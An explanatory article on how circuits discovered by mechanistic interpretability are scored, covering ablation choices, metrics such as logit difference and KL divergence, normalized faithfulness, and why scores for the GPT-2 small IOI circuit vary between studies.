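# Scoring Discovered Circuits: Faithfulness, Completeness and Minimality

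## What a circuit is and what its scores should show

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained neural network. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a part of the network that researchers propose is responsible for one particular behaviour. For example, GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), and a circuit for it consists of the internal parts that pick out Mary over John.

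A list like that is a claim that can be false. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed the best-known circuit for IOI and three criteria for checking such claims. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant to the task. Researchers have adopted these terms more widely than the formulas. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, complain that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc.

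Researchers traced the early circuits by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for connections in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and an algorithm can now propose a circuit for any task with a set of prompts and a metric. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that researchers then use the score to choose which candidate to present as the explanation. Public leaderboards also rank discovery methods by score.

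### The model as a graph

A transformer, the type of network that GPT-2 belongs to, reads a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. In between, the model carries one vector per token position through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and one MLP layer (a small feed-forward network), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both kinds of component add their output to the vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and neither overwrites it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step as

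$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l},$$

where $h^{l}$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what the attention heads add and $f^{l}$ is what the MLP layer adds.

Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, the input to a head in layer 9 is a sum in which each term comes from one earlier component. We can therefore treat the model as a computational graph whose nodes are the heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from node $u$ to node $v$ if the output of $u$ is one of the terms in the input of $v$. Since the stream keeps every term, a head in layer 2 has a direct edge to a head in layer 9.

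*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP layer each. Counting layers from 0, a component in layer $l$ can read the input embedding and the 13 components of each earlier layer, which makes $1 + 13l$ sources. A head has separate inputs for its query, key and value (roughly, what it looks for, what it matches that against, and what it copies), so each source gives it three edges. The heads have 31,320 edges in total. The MLP layers, which also read the heads of their own layer, add 1,014, and the final logits add 157, one for each source.

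A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Its size depends on how finely the researcher draws the graph, since nodes can also be single neurons, learned features, or a head at one token position. Comparing the reported sizes of two circuits is therefore of little use unless their graphs match. Wang and colleagues describe their IOI circuit as 26 attention heads, which is 18% of the model's 144 heads but 1.1% of its (head, position) pairs. Geng and colleagues describe the same circuit as 963 edges.

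### Running a circuit by ablating the rest

To test a circuit on its own, researchers run the whole model but overwrite the activations (the numbers a component outputs on a given prompt) of everything outside the circuit. They can't just delete the rest of the model, because every component was trained on inputs that include all the earlier terms, so something has to replace the missing ones. Overwriting an activation with a value that should carry no information about the task is called an ablation, or a knockout.

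Hanna and colleagues give the rule for edges. Let $i_e$ be 1 if edge $e$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not, let $z_u$ be the output of node $u$ on the current run, and let $z'_u$ be the replacement value. Node $v$ then receives

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\right].$$

As a made-up example, suppose three earlier components write 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 to one coordinate of a head's input, so its value in the full model is 1.5. The replacement values are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. If the circuit keeps only the edge from the first component, the value becomes 2.0 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.3. This generally changes the head's output, which is passed on even along edges that the circuit keeps. So $z_u$ in the formula is generally different from what $u$ outputs in the untouched model. The retained parts of a circuit therefore run under altered conditions, which causes much of the trouble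 with circuit scores.

Some researchers ablate whole nodes instead, which changes the component's output for every later reader at once. Wang and colleagues did it that way.

The replacement value is a choice, and three options dominate.

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to a vector of zeros, which removes everything the component writes, including any constant offset that later components depend on. Zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, and Wang and colleagues found that this method gave noisy results.

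Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the result depends on the choice of set. Wang and colleagues averaged over the ABC distribution, which has sentences with the same grammar as the IOI sentences but with three unrelated names, so no name repeats. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would have kept the information that a name repeats, which is half of what the model needs to solve the task. They computed the averages separately for each of their 15 sentence templates, because a given token position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

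Counterfactual patching uses the activation that the component has on a matched, corrupted prompt. It removes only what differs between the two prompts. Mueller and colleagues build their benchmark on it, and one argument in its favour is that a component then only ever takes values it would really take on some input. (Papers also speak of resample ablation, which covers this case and also the looser one where the replacement comes from some other prompt of the same kind.)

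With patching, the choice of corrupted prompt partly determines what the task is. Hanna and colleagues corrupt the IOI sentence by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely as answers. One could instead make Mary the giver, so that John becomes the right answer. A name would still repeat, so a component that detects only whether a name repeats would have the same activation on both prompts. Patching it would change nothing, and the test would miss it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend narrow corruptions for exploring and wide ones, which vary everything the hypothesis mentions, for confirming a finished circuit.

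### Three ways to measure the task

Once the circuit runs, someone has to compare its output with the model's. The usual metric for IOI is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}).$$

Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right and wrong names for GPT-2 small over 100,000 IOI prompts. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between their tokens, so 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The model prefers the right name on 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability for that name is only 49%, because much of the remainder falls on tokens that are neither name and are not part of the logit difference.

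When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than the others. Each component adds to the residual stream, and each addition changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount, so the total can be divided fairly cleanly among components. They caution that the difference can grow either because the correct answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's logit falls. An intervention that damages the whole model may lower the logit of a confident wrong answer and look like an improvement, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

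The probability difference does the same job with probabilities, and suits tasks with many right answers. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 41. Hanna and colleagues score it as

$$\sum_{y=42}^{99} p(y) \; - \sum_{y=00}^{41} p(y).$$

Probabilities respond to logits exponentially, so they distort the size of an effect. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also found that measuring effects by probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

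KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) drops the question of right and wrong answers and compares the two output distributions in full:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_{t} p_M(t)\, \ln \frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)},$$

where $t$ runs over the vocabulary, $p_M$ is the full model's distribution and $p_C$ the circuit's. It is 0 when they agree exactly and grows with any departure, whether the circuit does worse than the model or better. It needs no task-specific answer key, which is handy for automated search, and Conmy and colleagues used it for theirs. The price is that it also charges the circuit for differences that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study.

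Logit difference, probability difference and KL divergence can disagree about the same output. Suppose the full model gives Mary a probability of 0.60, John 0.02 and all other tokens combined 0.38, while the circuit gives Mary 0.30, John 0.01 and all other tokens 0.69. The odds between the names are 30 to 1 in both cases, so the logit difference is 3.40 for both and the circuit looks perfect. The probability difference falls from 0.58 to 0.29, so the circuit seems to recover only half the behaviour. The KL divergence, treating all other tokens as one outcome, is about 0.20. Which result matters depends on whether the paper claims that the circuit chooses between the names or that it produces the model's answer, so a score reported without its metric leaves the claim incomplete.

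### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. To find the heads that carry out this algorithm, they started at the logits and worked backwards, checking at each stage which earlier heads influenced the ones they had already found. They identified 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

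| Class | Heads | What they do on "When Mary and John … John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | at the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | signal the same repetition by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | at the last token, pass the signal on and turn the name movers away from "John" (S is the subject) |
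| Name movers | 3 | at the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | attend like name movers but write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | mostly copy names too, but matter chiefly when the name movers are gone |

The last two rows complicate scoring. The negative name movers lower the model's confidence in the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid large losses when it is wrong. A circuit that leaves these heads out can score higher on the task than the model itself. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only because ablating all three name movers at once reduced the model's logit difference by just 5%. They suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but did not test the idea.

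Wang and colleagues never ablated the MLP layers when they ran the circuit, so all twelve stay in place and the claim concerns attention heads only. The MLP layers do matter to the task. Knocking out every one after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, which means that on average the wrong name gets a higher logit than the correct one.

### What a false claim looks like

A claim fails on faithfulness when the named parts cannot reproduce the model's performance on the task. The full IOI circuit has 26 heads and recovers 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. When Wang and colleagues ran it without its four S-inhibition heads, the logit difference was 0.24. An explanation that named only the other 22 heads would still sound reasonable, since some detect the repeated name and others copy a name to the output, but nothing would connect the two groups.

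An incomplete circuit can still score well on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that has two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one route would pass the faithfulness test, yet the behaviour would continue if that route were removed from the model. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. A circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, comes within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit misses by 0.46. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit is better, but someone relying on it would wrongly predict what happens when the name movers are removed.

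Minimality is needed as a third criterion because the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself and leaves nothing out. If we added thirty heads that handle, say, punctuation to the 26 heads, faithfulness would probably still be excellent, but the circuit would include thirty heads that have no part in the behaviour. Many papers do not test for minimality. Heimersheim and Nanda remark that researchers typically claim only that their set of components is sufficient, not that it is the smallest.

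Removing one head at a time and checking whether the score moves can miss heads that a circuit needs. Removing a backup name mover may not change the score while the name movers are working, so a researcher who applied this test strictly might cut backups that the model does fall back on. Wang and colleagues counted a head as necessary if removing it makes a difference once some other set of heads is gone, and by that rule all eight backups stay in the circuit.

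## Computing normalized faithfulness

Normalized faithfulness uses three values of a metric $m$, each averaged over the prompts. The full model, with nothing ablated, gives $m(M)$. The empty circuit, where every node or edge takes its replacement value, gives $m(\emptyset)$. The circuit being scored, where only the nodes or edges outside it take replacement values, gives $m(C)$. These values are comparable only if all three runs use the same prompts and answer tokens and the two ablated runs use the same kind of ablation.

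### The three runs

With counterfactual patching on edges, the method that Hanna and colleagues use, the calculation for one pair of prompts goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component. The metric on this run is $m(\emptyset)$, since a circuit without edges would receive nothing but corrupted values.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt. The metric is now $m(M)$.
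3. Run the clean prompt again under the edge rule from the previous section: edges in the circuit carry current outputs, and all other edges carry the outputs stored in step 1. The metric at the end is $m(C)$.

Every step uses the answer tokens of the clean prompt. In IOI, step 1 measures Mary's logit minus John's, even though the second "John" has become "Sally". Step 3 must reproduce step 2 exactly when the circuit contains every edge, and step 1 when it contains none, so a mismatch in either case indicates a bug.

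An invented model has three heads, P, Q and R. P outputs 6 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, and Q outputs 2 and 0. R outputs half the sum of what it receives from P and Q, and the logit difference $m$ is the sum of the three heads' outputs. On the clean prompt R outputs 4, so $m(M) = 6 + 2 + 4 = 12$. On the corrupted prompt R outputs 1, so $m(\emptyset) = 2 + 0 + 1 = 3$. The circuit $C$ runs from the input to P, from P to R, and from R to the logits. When only this circuit is kept clean, R receives P's clean 6 and Q's corrupted 0, and outputs 3. The direct edges from P and Q to the logits lie outside the circuit, so they carry the corrupted outputs 2 and 0, and $m(C) = 2 + 0 + 3 = 5$. In this run P sends its clean output to R and its corrupted output to the logits, which distinguishes edge-level patching from ablating whole nodes.

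Before scoring, Hanna and colleagues also delete every node that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, and repeat until no such node remains. A head with no incoming edge in the circuit would receive only corrupted inputs anyway.

Some papers patch in the opposite direction. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the circuit that makes a model continue "The bridge was inspected by the" with a person and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing. They describe running the corrupted prompt and patching in the circuit's edges from the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not equivalent. In their made-up example, a head and a neuron together complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean output in a corrupted run is enough to recover the answer, because that output already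 includes the effects of the earlier steps. When they instead corrupt everything outside the circuit, the model still gives the answer only if all three paths of the mechanism stay clean. So if a paper patches stored clean activations into a corrupted run, a circuit that contains only the last step can score well. Heimersheim and Nanda advise corrupting the rest of the model when confirming a circuit.

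### Gap, ratio and normalized score

Wang and colleagues score the IOI circuit by an absolute gap. With $F$ for the average logit difference over IOI prompts, faithfulness is

$$|F(M) - F(C)|,$$

and smaller is better. The gap is 0.46 and $F(M)$ is 3.56, so the circuit's own logit difference is 3.10. Since 0.46 is 13% of 3.56, they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, a figure that later researchers have disputed. In terms of odds, the preference for the right name falls from about 35 to 1 to about 22 to 1.

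The gap is measured in logits, so it can't be compared between a task where the model's logit difference is 3.56 and one where it is 0.8. It also has no sign, so a circuit with a logit difference of 4.02 would have the same gap of 0.46 even though it outperforms the model.

Dividing solves both problems. The ratio $F(C)/F(M)$ is $3.10/3.56 = 0.87$ for the IOI circuit and would be 1.13 for the circuit that scores 4.02. But the ratio is only a fair measure if a fully ablated model would score 0, and often it would not. A logit difference of 0 means the output favours neither answer. If the right answer is a common word and the wrong one is rare, the ablated model will probably still favour the right answer, and the ratio includes that preference in the circuit's score.

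The normalized score moves the zero point to where the empty circuit actually lands:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use this form with mean ablation. They describe $m(\emptyset)$ as the model's "prior" performance, which it achieves with information about the task but none about the particular input. Hanna and colleagues write the same quantity as $(m-b')/(b-b')$, where $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's performance on clean and corrupted inputs. Mueller and colleagues chose the normalized form for their benchmark because scores of 0 and 1 have a clear meaning. At 0 the circuit recovers none of the difference between the empty circuit and the model, and at 1 its logit difference equals the model's. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1, and a score of 1 only guarantees that the circuit and the model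 agree on this metric.

For the three-headed model above, the ratio is $5/12 = 0.42$ and the normalized score is $(5-3)/(12-3) = 0.22$. The two can differ by much more. The numbers in this table are invented, and only the empty circuit changes from row to row.

| Invented case | $m(M)$ | $m(\emptyset)$ | $m(C)$ | Gap | Ratio | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer is a common word, the wrong one rare | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
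| The corrupted prompt makes both answers equally likely | 4.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The corrupted prompt reverses the answer | 4.0 | −4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

In the common-word case, the ablation removes only 1.0 of the model's 4.0, and the circuit restores 0.2 of that 1.0. Someone reading the ratio would conclude that the circuit explains most of the behaviour, when it explains only a fifth of what the ablation removed. In the reversed-answer case, the normalized score is too high. A circuit whose output favours neither answer has $m(C) = 0$ and still scores 0.5, because 0 is halfway between $m(\emptyset)$, which favours the wrong answer, and $m(M)$, which favours the right one. A normalized score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports $m(M)$ and $m(\emptyset)$.

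Marks and colleagues average $m$ over the dataset and then divide, while Punzo and colleagues divide for each pair of prompts and then average the results. The two orders can give different answers, because a pair whose clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal has a denominator close to zero and can produce a very large value. When they selected examples for circuit discovery, Punzo and colleagues kept only pairs that the model separates by more than 0.5, which also keeps the denominators away from zero.

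### Helping performance or matching the model

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals. Some want the components that raise performance on the task, while others want every component with a measurable effect on performance, including those that lower it. Papers mix the two, for example by searching for components with either positive or negative effects and then scoring the result as if only performance mattered.

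Whether a score above 1 is a success depends on the researcher's goal, as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model and 0 for the empty circuit. The helpful heads alone reach 5.0, a normalized score of 1.25, and adding the negative heads lowers this to 4.0, a score of 1.00. A researcher who wants to know what drives the right answer can leave out the negative heads and treat 1.25 as a success. If the aim is to describe what GPT-2 small does, including its faults, the negative heads belong in the circuit and 1.25 is as large an error as 0.75. Mueller and colleagues consider both goals legitimate and give each its own benchmark metric, CPR for performance and CMD for closeness to the model.

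The search also has to suit the goal, because a method can discard negative components before anyone computes a score. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute size of their estimated effect. They note that ranking by signed effect would produce a better-performing circuit but drop the components that matter through their negative effect. Conmy and colleagues found the same problem with their search algorithm, ACDC, which goes through the edges one by one and deletes each edge whose removal worsens the metric by less than a threshold $\tau$. When they optimized for logit difference on IOI, the runs never recovered the negative heads, because deleting a head that works against the right answer improves the metric. With KL divergence the runs recovered them, but only at very small values of $\tau$.

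The absolute gap rewards closeness to the model instead of raw performance, but Conmy and colleagues found it unstable as a search objective. During a single run of an early version of ACDC, the logit difference of the shrinking subgraph ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the model's was 3.55. When the subgraph's logit difference is above the model's, deleting a helpful edge narrows the gap, so the algorithm removes an edge that it would keep if the subgraph were below the model. The final circuit therefore depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the edges.

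### The metric inside the score

The formula accepts any metric, and Mueller and colleagues concede that "No choice of *m* is perfect." They use the logit difference, which Zhang and Nanda recommend partly because it gives finer control over what a patching experiment identifies. The logit difference can also be used for tasks without a single right answer. For GPT-2 small, Punzo and colleagues subtract the average logit of 450 nouns for things from the average logit of 450 nouns for people.

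In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) object to computing faithfulness from raw logits because people don't use language models that way and because, without the softmax, a few extreme prompts can dominate the average. They also reject KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, because it penalizes a circuit for changes unrelated to its task. They instead measure the circuit's accuracy on the task, which they call functional faithfulness.

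KL divergence does fit the normalized formula. The full model's divergence from itself is 0, so putting $m = D_{\text{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_C)$ into the score gives

$$f(C) = \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(C) - D_{\text{KL}}(\emptyset)}{0 - D_{\text{KL}}(\emptyset)} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(C)}{D_{\text{KL}}(\emptyset)}.$$

Khadka (2026) scores circuits this way in *MechRL*. KL is never negative, so the result can't exceed 1, even for a circuit that is more confident than the model. That is an advantage over the logit difference when the goal is to match the model. Conmy and colleagues called KL the least flawed of the metrics they tried for automated search, though it did poorly on their Python docstring completion task.

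Accuracy is the easiest of the three to interpret and the least sensitive. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.5 on every IOI prompt would give the right name the higher logit every time, yet recover only 14% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Punzo and colleagues saw a smaller gap in Qwen 3 4B, where the circuit's accuracy was already 97% at the size where it reached 85% faithfulness. They had also discarded every pair on which the model failed, which left 4,721 of 9,532 pairs for GPT-2 small. The model's accuracy on the remaining pairs is therefore 100%, and the circuit's scores apply only to those pairs.

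Yu and colleagues report that the well-known circuits drop to nearly random performance on their accuracy test. But they changed the ablation method as well as the metric, setting everything outside the circuit to zero, so the drop can't be attributed to the metric alone.

The choice of metric can change the normalized score a lot. In the previous section's example, the circuit halves the model's probabilities for both Mary and John. If an empty circuit gives each name 0.05 and everything else 0.90, the circuit's normalized score is 1.00 with the logit difference, 0.82 with KL divergence and 0.50 with the probability difference. The circuit also gives the correct name a higher probability than the other, so it is accurate when only the two names are compared. Accuracy is more useful alongside the logit difference or KL divergence than as a replacement for them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*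 (2026) reports accuracy alongside KL divergence, but it calls KL divergence "faithfulness" and uses "sufficiency" for accuracy together with the probability of the correct token.

### Where the 85% comes from

Wang and colleagues measured 87% but did not propose it as a threshold. The 85% threshold comes from Hanna and colleagues, who looked for circuits that contain 1–2% of the model's edges and recover at least 85% of its performance. They chose that target themselves, and nothing in the formula favours 85% over 80% or 90%. Punzo and colleagues used the same threshold and reported the smallest circuit that reached it in each model. That circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models. A stricter threshold would presumably have made all four circuits larger.

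The logit difference needed to reach 85% can also depend on the corrupted prompt. On IOI, if the corrupted prompt leaves the names equally likely, a circuit needs a logit difference of 3.03, or odds of about 21 to 1. If the corrupted prompt swaps the names' roles, so that the empty circuit scores about −3.56, a circuit needs only 2.49, or about 12 to 1.

Khadka dropped the shared threshold for this kind of reason. His method first narrows GPT-2 small to the 3,000 edges with the highest estimated importance and then prunes within that set, so no circuit is likely to score much higher than the whole set. The whole set scored 1.00 for predicting a gendered pronoun and as low as 0.85 for one version of the docstring task. A shared target of 0.90 would have been trivial for the pronouns and unreachable for that docstring variant, so he sets each target slightly below the whole set's score on that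 task. This makes the search fair, but readers then need each circuit's score, because reaching the target tells them little about how faithful the circuit is.

The threshold $\tau$ in ACDC limits how much KL divergence the removal of a single edge may add. Unlike the 85%, it does not set a minimum faithfulness for the finished circuit. Marks and colleagues also apply their threshold to single components. They set it high to get a circuit small enough to annotate by hand, and ended up with 86 nodes for how Pythia-70M, a small language model, makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. They report the circuit's faithfulness, 0.21, beside their account of the mechanism. At that score, most of the model's performance on the task comes from nodes the account leaves out.

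## How ablation and averaging choices change the score

The same circuit in the same model can get very different scores depending on how researchers ablate the rest of the model and average over prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured this effect in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* by varying the test on three published circuits while keeping their components fixed. The IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%, scored close to 150% in one version.

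### Six choices in one experiment

Miller and colleagues specify an ablation experiment by six choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | nodes are whole layers, heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or learned features |
| Component | the ablation overwrites a node's whole output, a single edge, or a complete path from input to output |
| Value | zeros, noise, a mean, or the activation from another prompt |
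| Token positions | all positions, or only the ones the circuit specifies |
| Direction | put corrupted activations into a clean run, or clean activations into a corrupted run |
| Set | intervene on the circuit, or on its complement (everything outside it) |

They compared seven earlier studies, including the IOI paper and the one that introduced ACDC, and no two had made the same six choices.

Complete paths are the most precise type of component to ablate, since they separate every route that information can take through the model. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left them out of their experiments.

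What counts as a good result depends on the direction of the intervention and the set of components it targets. In a clean run, ablating the circuit should destroy the model's performance, and ablating the complement should preserve it. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit's clean activations should recover performance, and restoring the complement's should leave it as poor as before. Researchers report both the performance preserved by ablating the complement and the performance recovered by restoring the circuit as faithfulness, although the "Nobel Peace" example showed that the two tests are not equivalent.

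### Nodes and edges

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Every head in the circuit therefore still sends its normal output to every later head in the circuit, including heads it has no claimed connection to. For example, the previous token heads can still write directly to the name movers, although the proposed route runs through the induction heads and the S-inhibition heads. The 87% score is thus for a circuit with more edges than the one they described.

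Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge outside the circuit, at the token positions that the circuit specifies. This version scored close to 150%, meaning the isolated circuit separated the two names about 1.5 times as much as the full model does. The result concerns them because this version of the test best represents the original claim.

Ablating more of the model can raise the score because some of the additional edges may carry signals that work against the right answer. The invented three-headed model from the previous section can show changes in both directions. Its circuit runs from P to R to the logits, and its normalized score under edge ablation was 0.22. If we instead ablate the node Q and leave P and R alone, P's clean output of 6 also reaches the logits directly, through an edge outside the circuit. The logit difference is then 6 + 0 + 3 = 9, and the normalized score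 rises to (9 − 3)/(12 − 3) = 0.67.

Now suppose the logit difference is three times R's output minus P's output, so P raises it through R and lowers it directly. The logit difference is 3 × 4 − 6 = 6 for the full model and 3 × 1 − 2 = 1 for the empty circuit. With edge ablation, R outputs 3 and the logits receive P's corrupted output of 2, which gives 9 − 2 = 7 and a normalized score of 1.20. With node ablation, the logits receive P's clean output of 6 through an edge that the circuit doesn't contain, which gives 9 − 6 = 3 and a normalized score of 0.40.

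The IOI result resembles the second case. On balance, the unclaimed connections must have lowered the logit difference. Cutting some of the input to the negative name movers, which lower the correct answer's logit, would raise the difference, but the re-scoring doesn't identify which edges are responsible.

Switching from node to edge ablation explains only part of the difference between 87% and 150%. Miller and colleagues also averaged the replacement activations over 100 prompts, many more than Wang and colleagues used for each template, and looked at the scores of individual prompts. Both changes tend to raise the score on IOI, as the next two subsections explain. When they compared node and edge ablation under the same conditions, edge ablation still scored substantially higher.

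Researchers still test circuits more coarsely than they specify them. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, most circuit studies keep all the outgoing edges of any selected component, and doing so raised the accuracy of one fixed set of edges by 0.22 to 0.85 points, depending on the model. The effect went the other way for IOI, so readers can't assume that a node-level score is always too high or always too low.

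### The prompts behind the ablation

The value that replaces an activation comes from other prompts, and the score depends on how many prompts are used. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their mean over ABC sentences, which contain three unrelated names. When Miller and colleagues used the activation from a single ABC prompt instead of the mean, the scores were systematically lower. The difference was statistically significant for node ablation (p = 0.00001) but not for edge ablation.

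The score also depends on the number of ABC prompts used to compute the mean. Miller and colleagues estimate that the original work used about seven prompts per template, and found that the score rises steadily as the number grows. About four prompts per template were enough to reproduce the published 87%, so a larger sample would have given the same circuit a better score. The small sample may have been an accident, because the public version of the code divides the requested number of prompts among the 15 templates, and a request for 100 leaves six or seven for each.

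A mean over a few prompts still contains some information about the particular names in those prompts. With one prompt, the mean is that prompt's activation, so mean ablation is the same as resample ablation. The random part of a mean shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a mean over four prompts keeps half of the random variation of a single prompt, and a mean over 100 keeps a tenth. Miller and colleagues suggest that noisy means push the model towards particular wrong answers, whereas a good mean only removes information. This hypothesis fits the lower scores for single-prompt replacement. A paper that reports a mean-ablation score should therefore give the sample's size as well as its source.

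The order of the names in the test prompts also changes the score. Researchers label the two forms of IOI template by name order, using A for the correct answer and B for the repeated name. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is ABBA, where the final A is the answer, "Mary". "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is BABA. The circuit's score was consistently higher on BABA prompts.

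Miller and colleagues don't explain this, but the mechanism Wang and colleagues propose suggests a possible reason. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, mainly by passing on the position of the first "John", which depends on the name order. The previous token heads write their signal at the token after the first "John", which is "went" in the ABBA sentence and "and" in the BABA sentence. The model may therefore process the two forms somewhat differently, and the 26 heads may capture one better than the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites supporting work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a circuit for each IOI prompt separately and found systematic differences between templates, including templates that differ in name order. Whatever the cause, the published 87% pools both forms, so a test set with more BABA prompts would have produced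 a higher score.

### A ratio of averages or an average of ratios

Even with the ablation fixed, there are two ways to turn results from many prompts into one percentage. Let $m_i$ be the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ the circuit's. Wang and colleagues averaged each over all prompts and then divided:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

One can also divide for each prompt and then average the $n$ results:

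$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_i = \frac{c_i}{m_i}.$$

Here are three invented prompts.

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 400% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.33 | 187% |

The ratio of averages is 3.33/3.5, or 95%. The average of the ratios is 187%. Neither describes any of the three prompts.

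The two numbers differ because they weight the prompts differently. Since $c_i = r_i m_i$, the ratio of averages can be rewritten as

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_i m_i r_i}{\sum_i m_i},$$

which is an average of the same shares, weighted by the model's own logit difference. Prompt 3 has a weight of 0.5/10.5, or about 5%, in the ratio of averages and a weight of one third in the average of ratios. Subtracting one from the other gives

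$$\bar{r} - R_{\text{avg}} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(r, m)}{\bar{m}},$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the model's average logit difference and the covariance is taken over the prompts. If the model favours the right answer on average, the average of ratios is higher whenever the circuit recovers larger shares on prompts where the model itself has a weaker preference. Miller and colleagues found it substantially higher for the IOI circuit, so the circuit must follow that pattern.

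The average of ratios can also become meaningless when the model's logit difference on a prompt is close to zero. If the difference on prompt 3 were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the share for that prompt would be 20,000% and the average of ratios 6,720%, while the ratio of averages would only move to 99.9%. If it were −0.01, the average of ratios would be about −6,610%. Miller and colleagues found several such prompts in the IOI data, with shares in the tens of thousands of percent, even though the model almost always prefers the right name.

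The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50 percentage points, so a few outliers don't explain the spread. Few prompts scored near 100%. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they ask researchers to report the worst case along with the average. The ratio of averages is the safer single number because near-zero denominators on individual prompts can't dominate it. But it doesn't measure the spread, so a report should also give the median and interquartile range of the per-prompt shares. In the example above, the median is 80% whether the model's logit difference on prompt 3 is 0.5, 0.01 or −0.01.

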